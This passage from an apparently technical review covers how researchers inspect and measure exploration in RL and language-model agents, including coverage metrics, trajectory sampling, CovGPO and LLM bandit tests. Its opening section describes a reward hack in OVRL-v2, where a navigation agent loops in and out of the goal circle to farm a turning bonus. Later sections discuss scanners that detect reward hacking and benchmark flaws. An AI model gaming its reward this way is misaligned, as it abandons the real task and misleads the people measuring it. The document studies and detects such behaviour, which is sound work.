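Plotting an agent's path can also expose reward hacking in the strict sense. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph. The agent starts in an unfamiliar building, moves by turning 30 degrees or stepping forward 25 centimetres, and should stop within a metre of that place.

The reward came from earlier work by other researchers. It paid 5 points for stopping near the goal and another 5 for facing it at that moment, and took away 0.01 per step. It also paid for progress, with one term for getting closer and another for turning toward the goal:

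turning bonus = θₜ₋₁ − θₜ within one metre of the goal, and 0 elsewhere

where θ is the agent's angle to the goal. Turning away costs as much as turning toward the goal earns, but only inside the one-metre circle. An agent can therefore enter the circle, turn toward the goal for a bonus, leave, turn back at no cost and enter again.

If each visit allowed a half turn, the bonus would be π, or about 3.1. A loop of 14 actions would lose 0.14 in time penalties, and the agent would lose the reward for getting closer when it left. Four such loops would still earn more than the 10 points for finishing properly, and an episode can last 1,000 steps.

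After about 300 million training steps, reward rose sharply while the success rate on new buildings dropped. The plotted path showed the agent repeatedly going in and out of the circle near the goal, which explained both changes. A single path can't show how common this loop was, but the researchers also closed the loophole and trained again. They set θ to π everywhere outside the circle, so that leaving it cancels any reward the agent earned by turning. The best success rate during training rose from 76.5% to 82.0%, and path efficiency rose from 44.1% to 58.7%. Since each figure comes from the best point in training, the comparison probably understates how badly the looping agent ended up.

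On a floor plan, this loop could look like the path of a fixated agent that keeps returning to a small reward. The reward record distinguishes the two agents, because the navigation agent would have lost points by stopping at the goal, as intended, while a fixated agent would gain points by searching.

The loop also went unnoticed in earlier work with the same reward. Yadav and colleagues suggest that it appears only in large enough experiments. Correcting the reward changed their smaller agent's success rate by less than a percentage point, so inspecting that agent alone might not have revealed the problem.

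### How to inspect an agent

Inspection should start with a sample of trials that the researcher hasn't hand-picked. One sensible scheme is to group the recorded trials by task and outcome, then draw some at random from each group. Grouping by outcome alone is not enough to detect fixation, because an agent that always takes the known reward may get the same outcome on every task. Grouping tasks by how much the hidden reward exceeds the known one solves this, since any difference between a good explorer and a fixated agent should be largest where the hidden reward is most valuable.

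Before viewing any trajectories, the researcher should write down what will count as exploration, as a return to a known reward, and as a failure to use something already seen. Yadav and colleagues labelled their navigation agent's failures by hand in a similar way. Their "exploration failure" category covered agents that circled in one small region or stopped far from the goal. About a third of all failures involved photographs of blank walls and other views that identified no particular place, so those failures were the fault of the test rather than the agent.

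The next step is to compare early and late episodes of the same trial. An agent that explores and then exploits should visit new places early and return to the best of them later. An agent that goes to the same place from the second episode onward may be fixated or may have found the best reward. An agent that keeps visiting new places until the end may be failing to use what it finds, as VMPO did.

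Watching can't settle these questions alone, because the agent's behaviour fits several explanations and the recorded tasks may never separate them. The researcher can separate them by changing the task. In the ten-attempt maze, with a known reward worth 1 and a hidden one worth 3, three changes test different abilities:

| Change | If the agent does this | it suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Move the known reward to another visible place | Goes to the new place | It pursues the reward |
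| | Goes to the old place | It has learned a location or route |
| Remove the known reward | Searches the rest of the maze | It can search, but doesn't while it has a reward to collect |
| | Revisits the empty spot or stops moving | It hasn't learned to search |
| Put a reward worth 3 elsewhere and lead the agent to it once | Returns to it on later attempts | It can use a better reward, and lacks only the search for one |
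| | Returns to the reward worth 1 | It fails to use what it has seen |

The third test estimates p, the quantity that Norman and Clune's explanation depends on. The researcher leads the agent to the better reward on its second attempt, then measures the share of the remaining eight attempts on which it returns there. That share is the estimate of p. An agent that returns every time earns 1 + 3 + 24 = 28, while one that always goes back to the smaller reward earns 1 + 3 + 8 = 12. An agent with a high p that still never searches must be stuck for some reason other than an inability to exploit.

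Leaving a better reward in the maze without leading the agent to it tests whether the agent searches. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent can't know the reward is there and may be right not to search. Deciding whether it was right requires a comparison with the best achievable return, and changing the maze can't provide that.

Langosco and colleagues set a precedent for the first test by moving the cheese in their experiment. Among the Alchemy studies, the closest precedent for the second test is by Sawyer and colleagues, who changed the chemistry after ten rounds without telling the models, so that what the models had learned stopped working. The models wrote a summary after each round and received some general facts about the game as hints. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully after an initial drop. ChatGPT-4o had improved well under the first chemistry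 but did no better than the random heuristic under the second. Without the summaries and hints, Gemini and Claude also failed to recover.

ChatGPT-4o's result shows the main weakness of such tests. If rewards never moved or vanished during training, an agent that copes badly may be facing an unfamiliar kind of task, so its failure is weak evidence of how it handles the usual kind. Researchers can partly control for this by making the same changes when testing an agent known to explore well. If that agent also fails, the changes are probably the cause.

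### How many trajectories to read

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction q of trajectories, the probability that n random ones all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must satisfy

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − q)

For a behaviour in 5% of trajectories, this gives 58.4, so the researcher needs 59. The calculation assumes that the viewer recognises the behaviour every time. If the viewer catches only a fraction s of the cases, qs replaces q:

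| Share of trajectories with the behaviour | Viewer catches all cases | Viewer catches 80% | Viewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

These figures apply to independent samples. Ten episodes from one trial are not independent, because the agent carries its memory from each to the next, so each trial counts once. Trials from one trained network also give no information about how the next training run will turn out. Seeing a behaviour once proves only that it occurs. In 59 trajectories, a behaviour with a true rate of 5% would appear about three times on average, far too few to estimate the rate well.

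A handful of trials is enough to detect an agent that always pulls the safe arm, but it takes a larger sample to detect one that explores in most tasks and stops exploring in a few.

When researchers deliberately sample some groups more heavily, they have to correct for it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded trials had unusually low scores. A researcher views 25 of those and 25 of the other 900, and finds early abandonment of the search in 10 and 1 respectively. The raw rate is 11 in 50, or 22%. Weighting each group by its true size gives

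0.1 × 10/25 + 0.9 × 1/25 = 7.6%

### Selective viewing, imagined intentions and cost

The correction works only if the sampling within each group was random. People tend to save and share the most striking recordings, and a talk or paper may show the one trial in which an agent did something memorable. A researcher who bases a claim on such a trial should report how many trials they viewed and the rule for choosing them.

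Viewers also tend to see purpose in movement. An agent that spins on the spot in Ray Maze might seem to be scanning its surroundings before choosing a direction, when it has learned never to go anywhere. One safeguard is to mix in recordings of a random player without telling viewers which are which. If they describe the random player as "testing a hypothesis" as often as the trained agent, their descriptions are weak evidence of the agent's purpose. The potion counts in Alchemy allowed much the same check, because the random heuristic showed what aimless play looks like.

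Viewing recordings takes little computation compared with the experiments that may follow. Wang and colleagues report that each VMPO experiment on symbolic Alchemy used 1.4 million processor-core hours, in addition to specialised chips, and every added input required another experiment. They analysed only VMPO in depth. They could build their ideal observer only because they had designed the game and could list every chemistry. For most environments, a researcher would have to rely on counts like those made for potions, blocked memory and changes to the task, none of which requires retraining.

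### Automated reading

Language models can now read far more trajectories than people can, but their reliability depends on what they are looking for. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built "scanners", language models instructed to grade a transcript for one type of flaw in a test of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. They compared the scanners' grades with those of human reviewers. The table gives the share of human-confirmed cases that each scanner caught.

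| Type of flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| Success by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% |

Using both scanners catches more flawed transcripts but also produces more false alarms. When checking whether agents had access to the answer, the pair wrongly flagged about 20% of clean transcripts. If 5% of transcripts had this flaw, only about one flagged transcript in six would be a true case, so people would still have to check the flags. Some false alarms came from missing context. In one test, for example, agents have to install their own software, and the scanners flagged the missing software as a broken tool.

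The human grades are also imperfect. Reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the final test set, which may have increased agreement, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have missed cases in long transcripts. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% after finding no cases, they recommend about 75 transcripts for human readers and 120 for scanners, assuming that people catch 80% of cases and scanners 50%.

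None of these scanners looked for fixation. Without the hidden facts, a trajectory may also mislead a model as easily as a person. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model tried to identify reward hacking from only the task description, the trajectory and the outcome. It was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the real cases and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate ones. The sample had only 40 trajectories, so the true accuracy could be close to 50%, but there is no sign that it was higher. The evidence that settled such cases was often outside the trajectory, in the grading code or in records of how the reward was produced.

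An obvious response is to give the automated reader more context. The judge in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) is required to read the task's files as well as the trajectory before deciding, and it can return a verdict that the evidence is insufficient. For a search task, the equivalent context would be a map of every reward in the maze, including those the agent never found, and a record of what the agent had seen before each move.

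## Measuring how much of the environment an agent visits

State coverage is the share of reachable states that an agent visits at least once. Researchers can compute it from a log of every state the agent visits, without reading each trajectory. They also don't need to know where the rewards are or how a perfect player would act, so the measure suits environments too complicated to build an ideal observer for. But an agent can visit many states without learning anything useful.

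### Four measures of visiting

Let S be the set of states that the agent could reach during a trial, and Vₖ the set of states it visits in episode k. Over a trial of n episodes,

coverage = |V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ| / |S|

The bars give the number of states in a set, and ∪ merges sets, so a state counts once however often the agent returns to it. The number of new states in each episode shows when the coverage rose:

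new(k) = number of states in Vₖ that are in none of V₁, …, Vₖ₋₁

Overlap compares one episode with the next:

overlap(k) = |Vₖ ∩ Vₖ₊₁| / |Vₖ ∪ Vₖ₊₁|

Here ∩ denotes the states that the agent visits in both episodes. The overlap is 1 if the two episodes cover exactly the same states and 0 if they have none in common.

None of these measures depends on how long the agent stays in a state. Visitation entropy does. If p(s) is the share of time steps that the agent spends in state s, then

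H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where the sum runs over all states. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is 0 for an agent that never leaves one state and log N for an agent that divides its time equally among N states, so the maximum for 16 states is 2.77.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) proposed finding a policy that maximises this entropy. Researchers have since applied it to different stretches of time. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) lists the long-run distribution over states, a discounted version that gives early steps more weight, and the average over a fixed number of steps. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) uses the long-run version. For a meta-learner, the long-run version would hide the early search, because an agent that searches for two episodes and then returns to its prize forever has the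 same long-run entropy as one that went straight to the prize from the start.

*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) focuses on a single trajectory of limited length, which is closer to what a meta-learner's trial requires. In the paper's example, an agent can cover a 4-by-4 grid in 15 moves without repeating a cell, for an entropy of 2.77. If it enters one cell twice in those 15 moves, it misses another, and the entropy falls to 2.69. After the agent has moved right twice and down once from the top left corner, moving right again would reach a new cell but make it impossible to cover the whole grid without a repeat. Efficient coverage therefore requires memory and planning, and an agent that always moves to the nearest new state can still search badly.

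### Equal return, different coverage

In another 4-by-4 grid, 23 means the cell in row 2, column 3. The agent starts each of the trial's four episodes at 11 and makes six moves, so the log holds seven positions per episode. The agent can collect a reward of 1 at 23 once per episode.

Agent A walks 11, 12, 13, 23 and stays on the last cell for its remaining three moves. Agent B also collects the reward on its third move every time, but it varies its route and then looks around:

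| Episode | B's positions | New cells for B | New cells for A | B's overlap with previous episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 12 13 23 24 34 44 | 7 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 11 21 22 23 33 43 42 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 11 21 22 23 33 32 31 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 11 12 13 23 24 14 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both agents earn 4. Agent A covers 4 of the 16 cells (25%), with an overlap of 1 throughout and an entropy of 1.15. Agent B covers 15 cells (94%), with an entropy of 2.59. B's extra exploration gains nothing if the grid holds no other reward, but if there were a larger reward at 42, B would find it in the second episode and A would never find it.

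B misses only cell 41. Visiting both 41 and the reward takes at least seven moves, so an agent can visit 41 only by giving up a point. B therefore covers nearly every cell without ever sacrificing reward to explore. If the prize were at 41, B would miss it for the same reason that Norman and Clune's agents missed better rewards in deceptive tasks.

### Agents on a frozen lake

In their study of exploration without a bonus, Rentschler and Roberts used state visits as evidence that their agent explored. The agent played Frozen Lake, a gridworld in which it must cross a board to a goal while avoiding holes. It received a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps and nothing otherwise. After each episode, the map changed with probability 1/n, so a map lasted n episodes on average. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, the small language model they also used in their bandit experiments.

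They varied how long each task lasted and how many tokens of history the agent could use. As before, random play scores 0 and an oracle 1:

| What they varied | Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per task | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
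| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | – |

Cutting the memory to 256 tokens did not lower the score on the bandit task but eliminated most of it on Frozen Lake. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the difference to episode length, because each crossing of the lake uses much more of the memory than one pull of an arm.

They interpret these drops as a collapse of exploration, because they consider total reward the best measure of it. But an agent with a short memory might search the board thoroughly, forget what it found, and earn just as little reward. The scores are good evidence that an agent needs memory and repetition to benefit from exploring. Coverage figures are needed to tell whether the agent also stopped exploring, and the paper gives none for the reduced versions.

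The bandit score had barely changed when training gave no credit for later episodes. To find out why, Rentschler and Roberts ran the same bandit many times with different random histories and measured the entropy of the agent's choices across runs. The choices varied widely when the agent had little experience and became more consistent as it gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that accidental details of the history supply the randomness that Thompson sampling gets by drawing a plausible value for each arm and pulling the arm with the highest value. Their experiments support this explanation, but they offer no theoretical proof.

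In some trials on Frozen Lake, the agent failed in a way that matches fixation. It found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. Because the reward is 1/t, an agent that keeps to a ten-step route for 20 episodes gets a total reward of 2, while a five-step route would give it 4. Stopping was correct if the first route was the shortest, but the paper doesn't report how often either case occurred. In other trials the agent never found the goal. The worst failures came from agents that spent long stretches walking into walls.

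*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), an earlier report by the same researchers, describes related behaviour. They trained a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data from 250 Frozen Lake maps and tested it on 50 new ones. The model improved with experience and nearly always avoided the holes. When it failed to find the goal, this was usually because it hadn't explored the whole map. It walked the same path repeatedly until it ran out of steps.

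Those tests forced the agent to explore by replacing its actions with random ones during the first 20 episodes on a map. The test program replaced every action at first, then gradually reduced the share to none. Without this help, the agent tended to settle into poor paths. Rentschler and Roberts suspected that this was partly because the training data mixed successes with failures, whereas an agent on a new map begins with almost nothing but failures. The later study adopted one of their proposed remedies, crediting actions with rewards from later episodes. It also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test, so neither study shows how well an agent explores from an empty memory.

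### Two readings of the same heat maps

The later study includes heat maps of where the agent spent its time on one map, combined over ten trials. Rentschler and Roberts describe the early visits as broad and the later ones as concentrated on paths to the goal. The table gives the percentage of time steps in each cell during episodes 1–3, followed by the percentage during episodes 8–30:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
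|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | Goal: 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | Hole: 2.3 → 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 | Hole: 2.9 → 0.0 | Start: 51.1 → 30.4 |
| Row 3 | Hole: 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 2.2 | 1.0 → 4.7 | 33.9 → 42.4 |
| Row 4 | Hole: 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 3.2 | 4.2 → 12.5 | Hole: 3.3 → 0.0 |

The early figures add up to 99.9% and the late ones to 99.8%, which is consistent with rounding. They give an entropy of 1.26 nats early and 1.50 late. For episodes 4–7 the entropy is about 1.59 nats, if the goal's share is the 0.9% missing from the other cells' total. By this measure the agent spread its time least at the beginning, when it was supposedly exploring most. The starting cell and the one below it account for 85.0% of the early time and 72.8% of the late time.

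Dwell time explains much of the conflict. The starting cell has holes above it and to its left, and the edge of the board to its right, so the only safe way out is down. An agent that walks into the edge stays in place, and each failed move adds a time step to that cell. Without the two busiest cells, the entropy of the remaining time falls from 1.79 to 1.56, in line with the paper's description. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether standing still counts. Counting entries into each cell instead of time steps would remove this problem.

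A higher entropy could also mean better exploitation. The shortest safe route from start to goal passes through six cells, including both ends. An agent that took it every time would divide its time equally among them, giving an entropy of log 6, or 1.79, higher than in any of the three periods. It would also spend a sixth of its time steps at the goal. The observed share was only 2.1%, so the late episodes in these ten trials were, taken together, far from efficient. The clearest improvement was the drop in time steps spent in holes, from 9.1% to 0.2%.

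Combining ten trials can also hide a lack of exploration, because ten agents that each keep to a different part of the board produce a broad map together. With trials of equal length, pooling can add up to log 10, or 2.30 nats, to the average entropy of a single trial, which is more than the total entropy of these maps. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two peers, one better than the other. In 30 runs, the agents tended to choose the better peer either nearly every time or almost never, because they committed within the first few rounds. If the runs had split evenly between the two peers, the pooled choices would have looked balanced even though hardly any agent had explored.

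The periods are also unequal, at 3, 4 and 23 episodes. A longer period gives the agent more chances to reach a rare cell, but makes a single visit a smaller share of the total, so the visit may round to 0.0%. Long episodes count for more than short ones, and an episode ends quickly if the agent falls into a hole early. A fairer comparison would use the same number of episodes in each period, compute the measures separately for each trial and show all ten results.

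### What coverage leaves out

Movement is an even rougher measure of exploration than coverage. Norman and Clune plotted how often agents moved in the treasure rooms as a proxy for exploration, but HyperX's extra movement there was mostly over cells it had already visited.

The number of different cells an agent visits can be estimated from its average reward. In the first episode the agent knows nothing about the room, so every new cell has the same expected reward, and returning to a cell in the same episode doesn't change the return. With eight objects on 81 cells and an average object value of −1, each new cell lowers the expected return by about 0.1. Visiting nine new cells in nine moves would give an average first-episode return of about −0.9, while an average of −0.2 would mean only about two new cells, however much the agent moved. By the same conversion, the random agent's return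 of −5.5 over ten episodes corresponds to between five and six different cells per episode.

Comparing coverage with effort helps identify this kind of wandering. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), a benchmark for models that search buildings using images, records the share of rooms an agent enters and the share of its allowed steps that it uses. An agent with low scores on both gave up too soon. One that used most of its steps but entered few rooms kept revisiting the same ones. The benchmark also counts an agent as stopping early if it chooses to end the search with rooms still unexplored, rather than running out of steps.

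An agent can still visit new states without learning from them. VMPO produced the information it needed in Alchemy but failed to use it, and coverage can't detect such a failure. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) found that giving language-model agents different strategies for exploring a map made only a modest difference to how well they answered spatial questions, and that the choice of model mattered more. Strategy may have made little difference because every strategy eventually covered enough of the map that further coverage added little.

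In large or continuous spaces, the result also depends on what counts as a different state. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave language models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden function. The models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries close to it. Suppose a model queries 40 different points between 60 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. It has visited 40 states if every number counts as its own state, but only one if the researcher divides the scale into ten equal bins.

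Researchers can instead count only the features that matter for the task. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which agents examine images of handwritten digits piece by piece, measures the share of the pen strokes that an agent has seen, so looking at blank background does not raise the score. It also measures how often the agent revisits places. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets language-model agents explore without a task and counts how many checkpoints they discover, such as key objects and distinct locations. After ordinary task training, the average coverage of one model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. This is evidence that training for reward can narrow what an agent looks at, but the percentages depend on which checkpoints the designers chose.

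### Reading coverage by episode and beside return

Good exploitation lowers the number of new states. Once an agent has found the best reward it can expect to find, it should take the same efficient route every time, with no new states and an overlap near 1. A fixated agent does the same from the second episode onward. A single coverage figure for the whole trial can't show when the agent stopped looking, so researchers should report new states for each episode, next to the reward for that episode:

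| New states early in the trial | New states late | Reward per episode | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Rises | The agent explored and used what it found |
| Few | Few | Flat | Fixation, or nothing better to find |
| Many | Many | Flat | Wandering, or failure to use what it found |
| Many | Few | Flat | It searched and found nothing better, or overlooked it |

The second and fourth rows each have two possible explanations. To decide between them for the fourth row, we can use the task's hidden facts to check whether the agent passed a better reward. For the second row, we also need an estimate of the best achievable return. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) likewise treats expected return as the final objective and coverage as a means to it.

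Measuring overlap and new states also detects a failure that entropy misses. An agent that keeps circling the same eight cells has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08, which is higher than in any of the Frozen Lake heat maps, but it finds no new cells after its first lap.

### A test of coverage as a training signal

If coverage is informative, training an agent to increase it should sometimes improve performance. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents with a method called CovGPO. The agents were not meta-learners. Each attempt was separate, and coverage measured exploration within that attempt.

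Their starting point was a common family of training methods that make several attempts at one task and compare the rewards. Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely, and the others less so. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they all have the same reward, and the comparison gives no direction for improvement. CovGPO then ranks the failures by how often they reached something new. For an attempt with T actions,

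P = (D − 1) / T

where D is the number of different observations in the attempt, including the first. The update uses each attempt's distance from the group's average:

A = λ (P − mean P) / (standard deviation of P)

Here A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt, and λ sets the strength of the signal, up to a default maximum of 0.3. If any attempt in the group earns a reward, the method compares rewards as usual and does not use coverage.

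P counts only the first visit to each observation. In one example, an agent shuttles between two rooms, and its observation changes on nine of ten steps, but only two of those observations are new, so its P is 0.2. An agent that heads toward the goal and reaches eight new observations has a P of 0.8. Counting every change would have ranked the shuttling agent above it.

The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding CovGPO to GiGPO raised success from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. Adding it to the simpler GRPO raised ALFWorld success only from 72.8% to 74.5%, which is within the variation between runs. The gains were also smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, where adding CovGPO to GiGPO raised ALFWorld success from 90.8% to 92.5%. Most results are averages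 over three seeds.

To find out whether the content of the signal mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced the coverage scores with other numbers:

| Signal when every attempt fails | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| None (GiGPO alone) | 86.7% |
| First-visit coverage | 92.2% |
| Every change of observation, revisits included | 88.9% |
| Random scores | 77.3% |
| Coverage scores shuffled among the attempts | 74.2% |
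| Coverage with its sign reversed (one run) | 22.7% |

Random and shuffled scores made training worse than no signal, so the gain from rewarding coverage didn't come merely from having some score to compare attempts by. Rewarding the attempts with the least coverage badly harmed training, although that result comes from a single run. Counting first visits worked better than counting every change of observation, but the difference is small for so few runs.

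The results also varied unpredictably with the strength of the signal. With the maximum λ at 0.5 and 0.7, real coverage scores gave success rates of 78.3% and 83.6%, both worse than GiGPO alone, but at 1.0 the rate was 91.4%. At 0.5, real coverage did about as badly as random numbers did in the main comparison. Yang and colleagues don't explain this pattern, which weakens the case that the content of the signal accounts for the differences in the table.

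Using coverage all the time did not work as well. With GRPO on ALFWorld, the success rate was 68.3%, compared with 72.8% without any coverage signal. A short success can have lower coverage than a long failure. For example, an agent that finishes in five steps and sees three different observations has a P of 0.4, while one that wanders for ten steps, sees seven and fails has a P of 0.6. A permanent bonus would push training toward the second agent's behavior.

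Even among failed attempts, higher coverage did not reliably mean that an agent was closer to success. Across 229 groups of failed attempts, the rank correlation between coverage and progress through the task was 0.18. When the researchers accounted for how often observations changed and how varied the actions were, the correlation fell to 0.05, with an interval that included zero. They also continued the highest- and lowest-coverage attempts from each of 246 failed groups for up to 25 more steps. Eleven of the high-coverage attempts and eight of the low-coverage ones then succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

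## The same failure in language-model agents

The agents that Yang and colleagues trained with CovGPO started every attempt afresh. A language model can also keep earlier attempts in its context window, the text it receives as input, and use them when it tries again. It then works much like RL², with fixed weights, the context as its memory, and behaviour that changes as the context fills.

### How far a language model is a meta-learner

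Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, describe this in-context learning as a form of meta-learning. The outer loop is the training that set the model's weights, and the inner loop is whatever the fixed network does with the record of its current task. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, write such an agent's policy as

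π(a | h), with h = (τ₁, …, τₖ₋₁, the current episode so far)

so the probability of the next action a depends on all earlier episodes of the same task. An RL² agent's policy has the same form.

The analogy is loose, partly because the training objectives differ. The outer loop of RL² maximizes total reward over a trial, whereas a language model's first and longest stage of training rewards it for predicting the next piece of existing text. The model's ability to learn from context is a by-product of that text, and the objective doesn't reward exploration. If a model with only this training stops exploring, Norman and Clune's account can't explain it, because this training never penalized exploration.

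A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, whereas an RL² agent has only what it learned from its training tasks. A language-model agent looking for milk in an unfamiliar kitchen can go straight to the fridge, and it is usually right to skip the cupboards.

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning that scores each episode separately. The agent then gets no reward for finding information that would help only on the next attempt. If it stops exploring, the cause may be that it was trained on the wrong objective, not that it is stuck in a poor local optimum.

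### Greedy bandit players

Schmied and colleagues tested Google's open model Gemma 2 at three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) on bandits described in words. The prompt places the model in a room with coloured buttons and lists the model's past choices and rewards, and the model picks the next button. Each bandit lasted 50 choices, and the researchers counted how many of the buttons the model tried at least once.

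When the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, the smallest tried 40% of ten arms on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten pulls, when the models settled on the best arm they had found. If the choice of arms were unrelated to their quality, an agent that tried 65% of them would miss the best one in 35% of bandits.

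But low coverage isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms and 50 pulls, trying every arm once uses 40% of them. There, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models finished with lower regret than UCB, which tries every arm. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and consider 50 pulls too few for 20 arms. The ten-arm results are therefore better evidence of fixation.

The smallest model had a different fault, which was copying the most frequent action in its context. Schmied and colleagues gave models invented histories in which one action appeared repeatedly, regardless of its reward. After many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the action with the best reward so far. Copying can be mistaken for exploiting the best-known action in an ordinary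 trial, because both make a model repeat itself. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from training on text.

### Stating a good strategy and not following it

A model might fail to explore because it doesn't know that it should. To test this, Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus is larger for arms the agent has tried less often, so an untried arm ranks above a familiar one.

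The model correctly calculated which arm to choose in 87% of cases. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. VMPO in Alchemy had the opposite problem, since its actions revealed the rules but it didn't use them.

The models could use information once they had it. When the test program made them try every arm at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB. In the earlier formula, its p was high and its e was low. It therefore failed because it explored too little, not because of the inability to exploit that starts Norman and Clune's trap.

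The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on a pool of 512 bandits. Training credited each choice with all the rewards that followed it in the same bandit, so the models could benefit from gathering information that improved later choices, as in RL². Regret fell for both models. The 2-billion-parameter model's coverage first dropped, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level after 30,000 updates. Anyone who stopped at 10,000 updates would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes the model explore less. Copying of the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35% when the context contained at most ten repetitions, but it stayed common after many repetitions.

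Adding a bonus of 1 point during training for trying each new action raised coverage from about 50% to 70%, still well short of UCB's. Training the model to imitate transcripts of UCB brought its regret close to UCB's. As when RL² imitated the Gittins index, the network was capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

### What tests from 2026 found

Gemma 2 was a modest model even when Schmied and colleagues tested it. Three tests from early 2026 included much stronger models and had mixed results.

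*Failing to Explore*, which described models settling on a local peak of a hidden function, also contains two other searches. In TreeSearch, some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while others start low and end high. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false switches, and most of the score depends on getting four particular ones right together. Only the best result counts, so a poor query costs nothing except one of the 48 available. The table gives the average score as a share of the maximum:

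| | Hidden function | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| The same, as four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| The same, as four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Simple explore-then-exploit program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple programs had some advantage because the same people wrote them and designed the traps, so the effect of splitting the budget is stronger evidence of poor exploration. A single run of 48 queries could include every query that four short runs make, so splitting can't help an agent that searches well. Yet splitting helped GPT-5 greatly on TreeSearch, where a model that enters a poor branch tends to follow it to the end. Four fresh starts gave it four chances to enter a good one. The full GPT-5 ran only with minimal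 reasoning, so these scores may understate what it could do.

In *Look Before You Leap*, models had up to 100 steps to explore three text environments without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, compared with 22% to 31% for three small open models. GPT-4.1 stopped exploring after an average of 25 to 51 steps, depending on the environment. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks in the same environments using each explorer's notes. Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0, while notes from the small models lowered it slightly. The share of checkpoints found was therefore a reasonable guide to whether an explorer had learned anything useful.

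Ordinary task training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 22.2% to 12.6%, much as it had for Qwen3-4B. In the household environment, the model stopped after 12 steps on average, down from 37. Part of this drop may reflect the unfamiliar assignment, since an agent that has learned to finish tasks quickly is likely to stop early when it has no task.

*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, includes a manual review of 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Limited exploration contributed to 38 of them, as the model settled early on a mediocre strategy without testing alternatives. Poor use of earlier evidence contributed to 27 and repeating invalid actions to 13, so many failures had more than one cause. Because the review covered only failures, these counts don't show how often the model explores badly overall.

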